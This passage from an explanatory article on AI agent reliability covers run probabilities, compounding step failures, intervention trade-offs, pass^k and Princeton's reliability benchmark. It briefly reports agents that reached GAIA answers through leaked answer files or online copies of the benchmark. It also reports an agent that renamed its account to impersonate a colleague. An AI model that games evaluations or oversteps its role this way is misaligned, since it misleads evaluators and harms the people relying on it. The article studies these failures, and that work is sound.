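The probability of a whole run of T turns is therefore a product, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(run) = P(E(0), O(0)) × P(A(1) | E(0), O(0)) × P(O(1) | A(1), E(1)) × … × P(A(T) | E(T−1), O(T−1)) × P(O(T) | A(T), E(T))

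The state updates add no factors of their own because the rule is fixed.

Suppose the customer has written about the broken headphones. The refund agent looks up the order with probability 0.9, and the database always returns the right record. The agent then searches for "refund faulty item" with probability 0.6, and the search returns the 90-day rule with probability 0.95. Finally, the agent issues the refund with probability 0.98, and the payment system always confirms it. The probability of this path is 0.9 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 1 ≈ 0.50, so the agent would take it in about half of its runs. Its success rate could be much higher, because other paths also lead to the correct refund.

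The fixed update rule leaves out changes from outside the run, such as another agent editing the order database. The model also covers only one run at a time. Tuesday's note about the customer would be part of Wednesday's starting state, but the formula doesn't describe how it got there. Oh and colleagues list agents that change between runs as an open problem.

### Splitting the total uncertainty

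Entropy measures unpredictability, usually in bits. It is the average of −log₂(p) over the possible outcomes, where p is each outcome's probability. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely options has 3 bits. Entropies add along a chain if each one is conditional on what came before, so Oh and colleagues can split a run's total uncertainty U into parts:

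U(run) = U(request) + the sum over all turns of [U(action, given the state and observation before it) + U(observation, given that action and the updated state)]

| Term | Step in the refund agent's run | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer writes about broken headphones | The wording, and whether the message identifies the order |
| Action 1 | The agent looks up the order | It may ask a question first |
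| Observation 1 | The database returns the order | Usually nothing, unless someone has changed the record |
| Action 2 | The agent searches the policy | The search terms |
| Observation 2 | The search returns a rule | The rule that ranks highest, if the index has changed |
| Action 3 | The agent refunds, refuses or passes the case to staff | The decision and the amount |
| Observation 3 | The payment system responds | A confirmation, a delay or an error |

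In the earlier policy search example, the choice between "faulty", "refund" and "time" at a temperature of 1 has an entropy of 1.37 bits, which counts towards the second action term. Greedy decoding on a deterministic server would reduce this entropy to 0. A web form that asks customers to select the faulty item would reduce the request term instead.

The observation terms are hard to estimate because the agent's operator doesn't know the distribution behind a customer's reply. Oh and colleagues tested whether the agent's own model could approximate that distribution. They used τ²-bench, in which a second language model plays the customer, and compared how improbable the customer's messages were under each model. The two models gave markedly different estimates.

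### Why unpredictable runs can still succeed

Four versions of the refund agent show that entropy reveals little about failure. In the last two, the customer has bought two pairs of headphones and hasn't said which pair broke.

| Refund agent | Entropy | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses among eight equally likely search terms, all of which find the 90-day rule | 3 bits | 0% |
| Always searches for "refund time limit" and refuses | 0 bits | 100% |
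| Guesses which pair broke | 1 bit | 50% |
| Asks the customer which pair broke, then refunds it | 1 bit | 0% |

Asking the question moves the uncertainty from the agent's choice to the customer's answer without lowering the total. Once the agent has the answer, the refund is certain. A method that only adds up uncertainty would rate the last two agents alike. Oh and colleagues criticize most existing methods for ignoring how agents reduce uncertainty by looking things up or asking.

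They also point out that high uncertainty at a step may reflect either the agent's ignorance or several equally good actions, and the number alone doesn't show which. Their goal for estimators is therefore that successful runs should, on average, have lower uncertainty than failed ones, which entropy doesn't guarantee. In their τ²-bench tests, the average uncertainty of the agent's actions did not clearly separate successful runs from failed ones. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply near the end of failed runs than near the end of successful ones.

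### The chance that a whole run succeeds

Lin and colleagues start from steps that either succeed or fail, and assume that a run succeeds only if every step does. The reliability R of a run with T steps is then

R = q(1) × q(2) × … × q(T)

where q(t) is the chance that step t succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. This formula is exact however strongly the steps depend on each other. If the refund agent finds the right order 99% of the time, then finds the right rule in 90% of those cases, and then decides correctly in 97% of the cases that remain, its reliability is 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.864.

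If each step fails with constant probability λ, the formula becomes R = (1 − λ)^T, so a small failure rate has a large effect on long runs.

| Failure rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 36% | 13% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.2% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 82% |

An agent with a 2% failure rate per step finishes 50 steps successfully 36% of the time. Reaching 90% would require a failure rate of about 0.2% per step.

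An agent that fails at a constant rate has a half-life, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to results from the research organisation METR, measuring a task's length by the time a human would need. If the rate is constant, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data, and took the pattern as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

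Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord has since changed position, concluding in 2026 that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao argues that a curve of success against task length can't show whether the rate declines within a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a failure rate of 1% per step and the other half 10%. Across all tasks the failure rate starts at 5.5%. After 10 steps most of the runs on hard tasks have failed, and the rate among the surviving runs is 3.5%. After 50 steps it is 1.1%, although the rate has not changed within any task.

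Repeated runs can help show whether the failure rate is constant during a task. If it is constant and the runs are independent, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task. If they both succeed more often than that, the failure rate probably rises during a task. Zhao found signs of a rising rate for five leading models in one release of METR's data, but in a later release the result depended on how researchers had obtained the human times. The method also assumes that longer tasks are no harder per minute, which these data can't confirm. The constant-rate table is therefore useful for rough planning, but agents aren't known to fail at a constant rate.

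### Why separate step accuracies can mislead

The reliability formula multiplies the success rates of the steps, each measured among runs with no earlier failures. An operator can easily measure each step's overall success rate, but multiplying those rates gives the right answer if the steps are independent and can be badly wrong if they are not.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two steps that depend on a single toss of a fair coin. Each step succeeds 50% of the time, so multiplying their success rates gives 25% for the run. If both steps succeed on heads, the run actually succeeds 50% of the time. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the run never succeeds. An operator who measured the steps separately would see a 50% success rate for each in both cases.

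For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each succeed with probability 0.9 and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, both succeed with probability 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.855, compared with 0.81 if they were independent. The second step succeeds 95% of the time after a success (0.855 ÷ 0.9) but only 45% of the time after a failure, so failures tend to occur in the same runs and more runs have none.

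An agent's errors are likely to be positively correlated because later steps build on earlier ones. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a "spiral of hallucination", in which an early mistake enters the agent's history and later steps treat it as fact. If the refund agent misreads a delivery date, it may search for the wrong rule, refuse the refund and write an explanation based on the wrong date. The run had already failed at the first mistake, so the later mistakes don't reduce its chance of success any further. But they do lower the measured accuracy of the later steps, so an operator who multiplies the steps' accuracies together will underestimate the agent's reliability.

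*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that positively correlated errors make long runs exponentially more likely to fail than independent errors would. This can't be true if the failure rate of each step stays the same, because the chance that at least one step fails is never greater than the sum of the separate failure rates. If two steps each fail 10% of the time, at most 20% of runs fail. The share is 19% if the failures are independent and 14.5% if their correlation is 0.5. The paper also reports that reliability declines faster than linearly as tasks get longer. That may well be right, but correlation alone would not explain it, whereas a failure rate that rises as the context grows could.

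### Measured correlation between steps

Direct measurements of this correlation are scarce. Lin and colleagues found none in the literature they reviewed, so they took their own in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. An agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, made 512 attempts at 134 games, with a limit of 50 steps. The game includes a planner that works out the remaining steps to the goal from any state, and they counted a step as correct if it didn't lengthen that plan. They compared the product of the separate step accuracies with the actual reliability.

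| Length | Product of step accuracies | Actual reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.490 | 0.622 |
| 50 steps | 0.139 | 0.274 |

By step 50, multiplying the per-step success rates underestimated reliability by about half. Some of the gap probably comes from differences between games, since a hard game produces errors at many steps even if none of them causes another. The agent played each game about four times, so the researchers could measure the correlation within a game, where difficulty is the same. They correlated each step's success with whether all earlier steps had succeeded, using three definitions of success, and repeated the experiment with a second model.

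| Definition of a successful step | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining plan gets no longer | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| The game allows the action | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| The step makes progress towards the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

All six correlations are positive, though the one for Llama under the most lenient definition of success is too small to distinguish from zero. There is good evidence for some positive correlation in ALFWorld, but the size of the correlation depends heavily on how success is defined. The results may not carry over to a shop's customer service, because both models are small and a household game with a perfect planner is much more orderly.

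In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues removed most of the ways in which one step can affect another. They had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions, all school mathematics or all trivia, in either one shared context or separate contexts. The correlation was near zero in three of the four conditions. It was 0.089 for mathematics problems in a shared context, but even that result is weak because the researchers did not adjust for running four tests. Steps in an agent's run are linked much more closely, since each action changes what the agent sees next.

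### Retries and repairs

The reliability formula assumes that no failure can be repaired. Many agents retry a failed tool call, reword a search or revise their plan, so a failed step doesn't always mean a failed run.

Retries could help a lot if the agent notices its mistakes. Suppose an agent fails 2% of its steps, notices every failure and retries once, with the same 2% chance of failing again. Its failure rate per step drops to 0.04%, and its reliability over 50 steps rises from 36% to 98%. If it notices only half of its failures, reliability rises to just 60%. The calculation also assumes the second attempt is independent of the first, but an agent that has misread a delivery date will probably repeat the mistake if the wrong date is still in its context.

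In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, agents often recovered from their first error but seldom won the game. After the first error, the planner's remaining plan returned to its earlier length in about 60% of runs for both models, but only 10% of the Qwen runs with an error and 8% of the Llama runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents had used to recover. Games that produce errors are also likely to be harder, which would lower the success rate. The reported figures also imply that nearly 70 of the Qwen runs failed without an error, which was possible because a step that made no progress still counted as correct.

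*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the original fault. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. These figures can't show how often agents recover, because the sample contained only failures. The annotations also came from a language model that read each run once.

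Researchers can avoid the no-repair assumption by redefining a successful step. Lin and colleagues describe a version in which a step succeeds if the run could still reach its goal afterwards, which makes the product formula true by definition. A poorly worded policy search would count as a success because the agent can search again, while paying a stranger who won't return the money would count as a failure. However, operators usually can't tell during a run whether success is still possible.

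### Equal risk, different responses

Lin and colleagues compare an agent that opens the wrong file with one that sends an email to the wrong person. Both runs may be equally likely to fail, but the agent can close the file and can't recall the email. An operator deciding whether to step in needs to know how much difference the intervention would make. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the advantage of an intervention as

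advantage = expected score if the operator intervenes − expected score if the agent continues

Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, stopping scores 0, and handing the case to staff subtracts 0.05 from the score. The refund agent has either opened the wrong customer's file or emailed a customer's details to a stranger. In both cases it has an 80% chance of failing if it continues. Staff could rescue 90% of the wrong-file cases, but only the 20% of email cases in which the stranger deletes the message unread.

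| Expected score | Wrong file opened | Wrong email sent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent continues | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Staff take over | 0.75 | −0.65 |
| Agent stops | 0 | 0 |

Handing over to staff has an advantage of 1.35 after the wrong file and −0.05 after the wrong email, when the agent should stop instead. A rule that calls staff whenever the risk exceeds 70% would be wrong after the email. The shop would gain more from an intervention before the agent sent it.

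To measure how often this happens, Zhang, Wan and colleagues replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen point, then tried letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and stopping. They also trained a model to predict failure. When the predicted risk was above 0.7, handing over was the best option 46% of the time and stopping was best 48% of the time. Better calibration can't separate these cases, because it changes the predicted risk for each state but not how the states rank. In one test, recalibration reduced the error in a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 without improving the decisions.

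The researchers then trained a controller on the outcomes of interventions and tested it on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when needed. It handed over fewer tasks than a controller that reacted to predicted failure (35% against 48%) and had a higher success rate across all 300 (45% against 37%). Handing over every task gave a success rate of 40%. The advantage is limited to a favorable setting. The agents used small models, the gains on two question-answering benchmarks were small, and the controller's average score was only 0.03 higher than stopping every task at the start.

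An intervention can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the change in the success rate as

change = p × r − (1 − p) × d

where p is the failure rate without intervention, r is the share of failures that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of successes that it spoils. Intervening helps only if p is greater than d ÷ (r + d). Suppose the refund agent fails 10% of the time, and interruptions rescue half of its failures but spoil 5% of its successes. The success rate would then rise by only half a percentage point (0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.05).

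Vasudev and colleagues tested a monitor that ranked failing examples above successful ones 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning. On HotpotQA, this reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate by 25 to 30 percentage points. On ALFWorld, a pilot with Qwen3-8B found that intervening rescued 12% of runs that would have failed (r) and broke 56% of runs that would have succeeded (d), so it would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and the best method in the full test raised its success rate by 2.8 points.

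Undoing an action is also harder outside a simulator. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. They describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question through a company's chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's state would not have changed the account's name back. Retrying an action can also cause harm. Payment systems often use an identifying key to reject duplicate requests, but an agent's model writes each request anew, so the key may not match and the customer may receive two refunds.

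Software can instead add checks to irreversible actions from the start. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. In one test, the software blocked destructive calls until the agent cited new, checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. This cut harmful over-correction by about 72% across GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. These agents accepted more false accusations than agents told in writing to demand evidence, but they could do less damage.

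With a similar rule, the refund agent could look up orders and search the policy freely, but would need evidence or confirmation before it paid or emailed anyone. The rule requires no estimate of risk, but the shop would still have to decide which tools the rule covers, and it might leave out account renaming because that doesn't seem dangerous enough.

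## Benchmarks with repeated runs: whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Agent benchmarks usually report only the average success rate over a set of tasks. An agent that averages 80% may fail on the same tasks every time or on different tasks each time, and its operator can plan only for failures that recur. Some researchers therefore run each task several times. A group at Princeton University did this with models released over about two years and concluded that agents had become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable.

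### Two agents that average 80%

Suppose agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest. Both average 80%. A's chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task is 0.8^8, or 17%. For B, the chance on a randomly chosen task is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6^8, or 51%.

| Successes in a row | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
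| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 68% |
| 4 | 41% | 56% |
| 8 | 17% | 51% |

B is easier to use safely because its operator can find the tasks it always gets right and send the others to staff, whereas A has no such tasks. For an average success rate of a, the chance of k successes in a row ranges from a^k, if the agent is equally likely to succeed on every task, to a, if it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others.

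*τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, tests agents on customer service requests in retail and air travel. It made pass^k ("pass hat k") a standard measure. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k, an older measure from code generation, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass@k suits work in which software can test every attempt and keep a good one. A customer service agent can't issue a refund several times and keep the best attempt, so pass^k suits its work better.

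To estimate pass^k from n runs of a task, researchers calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If a task succeeds in four runs out of five, four of the ten possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4. The estimate of pass@3 is 1, because every group of three includes a success. Cubing the observed success rate gives 0.51, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

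In 2024, the best agents on τ-bench, such as one built on GPT-4o, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but their pass^k is still lower than their average success rate. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on operating software products and gives no partial credit. The best of its 11 models, Kimi-K3, averaged 73.8%, with a pass@3 of 87.6% and a pass^3 of 58.8%, so about 29% of the tasks had both successes and failures in three runs. If Kimi-K3 had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^3 would have been 40%, so it is more like agent B than agent A.

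*When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that the best of four runs scored higher than the average of the four in all 76 configurations it compared. This is almost inevitable, since the best run equals the average only when all the runs score the same. The size of the gap is more informative, and it reached 19.4 points for one pairing of model and agent software on a set of coding tasks.

Pass^k also rises when an agent simply becomes more accurate. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these customer service tasks to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the average success rate to measure consistency. For eight runs, this gives 0.21 for agent A and 0.64 for agent B. An agent that succeeded 95% of the time on every task would score 0.70, even though its failures would be as hard to predict as A's. Testing whether reliability has kept up with accuracy requires measures that don't improve automatically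 when accuracy does.

### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and industrial plants, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They then defined twelve measures of agent reliability, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

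| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | How far a task's runs agree in success or failure |
| Consistency | Actions used | How similar the frequencies of each kind of action are between runs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the edit distance between runs, as a share of the longer run |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
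| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with simulated tool failures ÷ normal success rate |
| Robustness | Environment | Success rate with altered data formats and tool interfaces ÷ normal success rate |
| Robustness | Wording | Success rate with reworded requests ÷ normal success rate |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the frequency of success |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
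| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity when it did break one |

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score, using only the Brier score to measure predictability. They report safety separately, because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

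The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and run code. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent ran every task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as the server's arithmetic and, on GAIA, the live web. Rabanser and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword every task five times as a hurried user might, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, they simulated timeouts and server errors, or changed field names and date formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

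### The corrected formula for outcome consistency

Outcome consistency is 1 if a task always succeeds or always fails, and is meant to be 0 if it succeeds half the time. The calculation was wrong in an early preprint of the study. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's website, explains the error and credits the four readers who reported it.

If a task succeeds in a share p of its K runs, the variance of the results is p(1 − p). The preprint instead used the sample variance, which is larger by a factor of K/(K − 1), and divided it by p(1 − p):

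preprint consistency = 1 − [p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1)] ÷ [p(1 − p)] = 1 − K/(K − 1)

With five runs this is −0.25 for every task with mixed results, whatever the mixture, and the software replaced negative scores with 0. The corrected formula divides the ordinary variance by 0.25, the largest variance that a pass-or-fail task can have:

corrected consistency = 1 − p(1 − p) ÷ 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

| Successes in five runs | Preprint formula | Corrected formula |
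|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

Princeton attributes the problem to the sample variance, but changing that alone would not have fixed the formula. The population variance divided by p(1 − p) is exactly 1, so tasks with both successes and failures would still have scored 0. The new divisor allows scores between 0 and 1.

The preprint's consistency scores are therefore too low and can't be compared with the final ones. The corrected formula gives agent A a score of 0.36 and agent B a score of 0.52, if their true success rates are known. With only a few runs, the formula still makes agents look more consistent than they are. Its expected value is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K, so a task that an agent completes exactly half the time scores 0.20 on average over five runs, not 0. This bias matters little when comparing agents that all had five runs, but a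 score from five runs can't be compared directly with one from fifty.

### Consistency in results, paths and cost

The tracker's overall table gives corrected scores for all 15 agents. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, scores 0.80 for consistency, mostly because it fails the same tasks every time. The least consistent agent succeeds 50.3% of the time.

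Across repeated runs, agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. Scores for the 15 agents averaged 0.84 for the kinds of action used and 0.70 for their order. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern. The refund agent's Friday run scored only 0.33 on tool-sequence agreement, but it would score 1 for actions used because it contained the same three actions as run A in a different order.

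Resource consistency is e^(−CV), where CV is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average), averaged over cost, time and number of calls. If four runs of a refund cost 3 cents each and a fifth gets stuck and costs 18 cents, the average and standard deviation are both 6 cents, and the cost score is e^(−1), or 0.37. The agents scored between 0.68 and 0.81, so their resource use typically varied by roughly 21% to 39% of the average. It varied more on GAIA than on τ-bench, and for most models it became less predictable on harder questions. An operator who budgets from a handful of trial runs could therefore underestimate the cost of difficult cases.

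Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. The scoring method could also explain why smaller models' results are so consistent, though not necessarily why the paths they take are. A small model that never solves a hard task gets a perfect consistency score on it, while a larger model that solves it half the time scores 0, although most operators would prefer the larger model.

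### Rewording, faults and changed formats

Agents handled simulated faults and altered formats better than ordinary changes of wording. In the tracker's table, 12 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 for faults and 9 for altered formats, but only 2 do for reworded requests. The scores for reworded requests range from 0.76 to 0.96.

The drops were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a reworded airline request still leads to one of a few valid sequences of tool calls, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can lead the agent to a different web search, which compounds the misunderstanding. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) similarly found on three benchmarks that small changes to a task could make an agent's strategy collapse even when it had the knowledge it needed. Comparing execution paths revealed this better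 than comparing average success rates.

The Princeton measure may understate the sensitivity because it is a ratio of two averages. If rewording broke ten tasks and fixed ten others, the score would still be a perfect 1. However, there are only 26 airline tasks, so an agent that always solved just one of them in the original wording and never in the rewordings would lose 3.8 points of accuracy.

The high fault scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers injected faults into 20% of calls, but their published procedure retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive attempts. All three retries fail in 10.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only 2.1% of calls return a lasting fault to the agent. An agent that makes ten calls has a 19% chance of getting at least one lasting fault, compared with 89% without retries. Rabanser and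 colleagues also acknowledge that their format changes cover only a small part of what agents encounter in practice, where databases move and tools change version.

### Leaked answers and newer models

While preparing the final version, Princeton found three ways in which agents could reach GAIA's answers:

- The folder that an agent could read contained a file with the correct answer as well as the question.
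- The paths of attached files included the benchmark's name, which told the agent that it was taking a known test.
- Copies of the benchmark were available online, and in many cases agents went straight to one and looked up the answer.

The researchers removed the answers and the name, and blocked common websites that host copies. An agent that looks up an answer may do so every time, so leaks can inflate consistency as well as accuracy. The researchers also repaired faults in the agent's software, including a missing component that had made it fail every task with an Excel file. That fault would have lowered accuracy while making failure more consistent. Errors in a benchmark's answer key distort other measures, such as calibration. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents appeared better calibrated on the 26 verified airline tasks than on the full 50. A wrong key makes a correct and confident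 agent look overconfident.

The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, were all clearly more accurate than their predecessors. Their reliability improved a little on τ-bench, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than the model before it. Over the whole period, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

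The three companies have released stronger models since, including GPT-6 Astra, so these results may not hold for current agents. There is little evidence on later models. *E-Bench* includes Claude Opus 4.8, which Princeton had not yet tested, and found a large gap between pass@3 and pass^3 for many of its models, but without earlier results it can't show a trend. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports that GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 on the same private tasks, in both single and repeated runs. Toloka, which sells AI testing services, acknowledges that it ran the two models at different times and couldn't check whether the provider's systems had changed in between.

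### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy depends partly on the scale. In the tracker's table, the agent with the lowest reliability score has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, and the agent with the highest has 74.6% and 0.87. On a 100-point scale, the second agent is 58 points higher in accuracy and only 18 points higher in reliability, but a score that starts at 0.69 has less room to rise. Those increases are 70% of the gap between the first agent and perfect accuracy, and 58% of the gap between it and perfect reliability. By this measure reliability still lags, but by much less than the raw difference suggests.

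The choice of components matters even more:

| Component of the overall score | Lowest-ranked agent | Highest-ranked agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Predictability (Brier score) | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

Even the weakest agent scores 0.92 on robustness, so this component has little room to improve and keeps the overall score nearly flat. An agent that always states full confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so the Brier component tends to rise with accuracy. It accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the two agents, and without it the improvement in reliability would look even smaller. An operator who cared only about rewording, or only about cost, would get a different ranking again.

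Consistency, the component closest to the everyday meaning of reliability, has little relation to accuracy in these results. An agent with 27.6% accuracy scores 0.76 for consistency, and one with 80.0% scores 0.77. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* reports the same outcome consistency, 0.70, for agents with 34.7% and 71.5% accuracy. Those two agents still differ greatly for someone who depends on their results. If the accuracy figures come from the same five runs, the scores imply a pass^2 (the chance that two attempts at a task both succeed) of about 25% for the weaker agent and 62% for the stronger one.

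The stronger agent is much more likely to succeed twice in a row, but its results vary across runs as much as the weaker agent's do. Part of the apparent lag in reliability follows from how outcome consistency is defined. When a model improves from never solving a task to solving it 60% of the time, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. Consistency would recover only once the model solved the task nearly every time.

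In the blog post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their choice of measures is partly subjective, but point out that they settled the list before running any experiments, so they couldn't have picked measures to suit their conclusion. They think accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering for unsupervised, high-stakes work. A shop that handled 10,000 refunds at 99% accuracy would still get 100 of them wrong, with no way of knowing which. They acknowledge that reliability could be improving quickly even if accuracy is improving faster, but they doubt that reliability will reach 100% soon because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

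There is good evidence that outcomes remained inconsistent for the models tested, especially on GAIA. The evidence that reliability generally lags behind accuracy is much weaker, because it comes from two benchmarks, with five runs per task and a single version of the agent software for each benchmark.

### Separating hard tasks from inconsistent agents

Scores vary because some tasks are harder than others and because the same agent gets different results on the same task. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a standard measure in psychology and medicine, separates the two:

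ICC = variance between tasks ÷ (variance between tasks + variance between runs of the same task)

An ICC near 1 means the task almost entirely determines the result, and an ICC near 0 means repeated runs of one task differ as much as runs of different tasks.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues ran each question 64 times with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search. They used all three difficulty levels of GAIA and 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents. They report accuracy, ICC and the variance between tasks. The variance between runs, in the last two columns, is calculated from these figures.

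| Benchmark | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, GPT-5 | ICC, GPT-4o | ICC, GPT-5 | Variance between runs, GPT-4o | Variance between runs, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | 22.7% | 62.3% | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| GAIA level 2 | 23.2% | 54.2% | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| GAIA level 3 | 6.6% | 44.2% | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| FRAMES | 63.5% | 77.3% | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

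Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is both more accurate and more consistent than GPT-4o on GAIA, but less consistent on FRAMES. The ICC supports this, but at level 3 GPT-5's results varied about twice as much between runs as GPT-4o's. GPT-4o failed nearly every level 3 question, so its scores hardly differed between questions, and even small variation between runs produced a low ICC. Princeton's outcome consistency, which equals 1 minus four times the variance between runs, would be about 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for GPT-5 at that level. Both measures are reasonable, but they rank the two models' consistency at level 3 in opposite order.

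The estimated ICC also changes with the number of runs. For GPT-4o on level 3, it was 0.38 after four runs, 0.34 after eight and 0.30 after 64. The estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest, so five runs are too few for a stable estimate on the tasks where agents vary most.

When the total number of runs is fixed, more runs per task mean fewer tasks. If V is the variance between tasks, W the variance between runs, n the number of tasks and T the runs per task, the variance of the average score is V/n + W/(nT). When V is five times W, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give an average with a 68% smaller standard error than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. Using many tasks is therefore the better way to measure accuracy, but a study of consistency still needs several runs per task. A benchmark designed to rank models with little compute will tend to measure their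 reliability poorly.

How variance between runs compares with variance between scenarios also depends on the type of task. *EVA-Bench* (2026) found that for voice agents, variance between runs was greater on all nine of its measures. In *AgentLens* (2026), one coding agent attempted each of 32 test cases five times. Fifteen always passed, one always failed and 16 varied, yet the agent's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

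*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) notes that an ICC can mislead if some runs finish without making a genuine attempt, for example by using the wrong model. It therefore calculates the ICC twice, once for all runs and once for genuine attempts only. The second is easier to interpret but leaves out some of the failures an operator would most want to know about.

### Model or agent software

A model's score also depends on the agent software around it. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much this affects rankings, using 22 benchmarks that include GAIA and τ-bench. Within one benchmark, they express the reliability of a ranking of models as

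reliability = M ÷ (M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(t × s))

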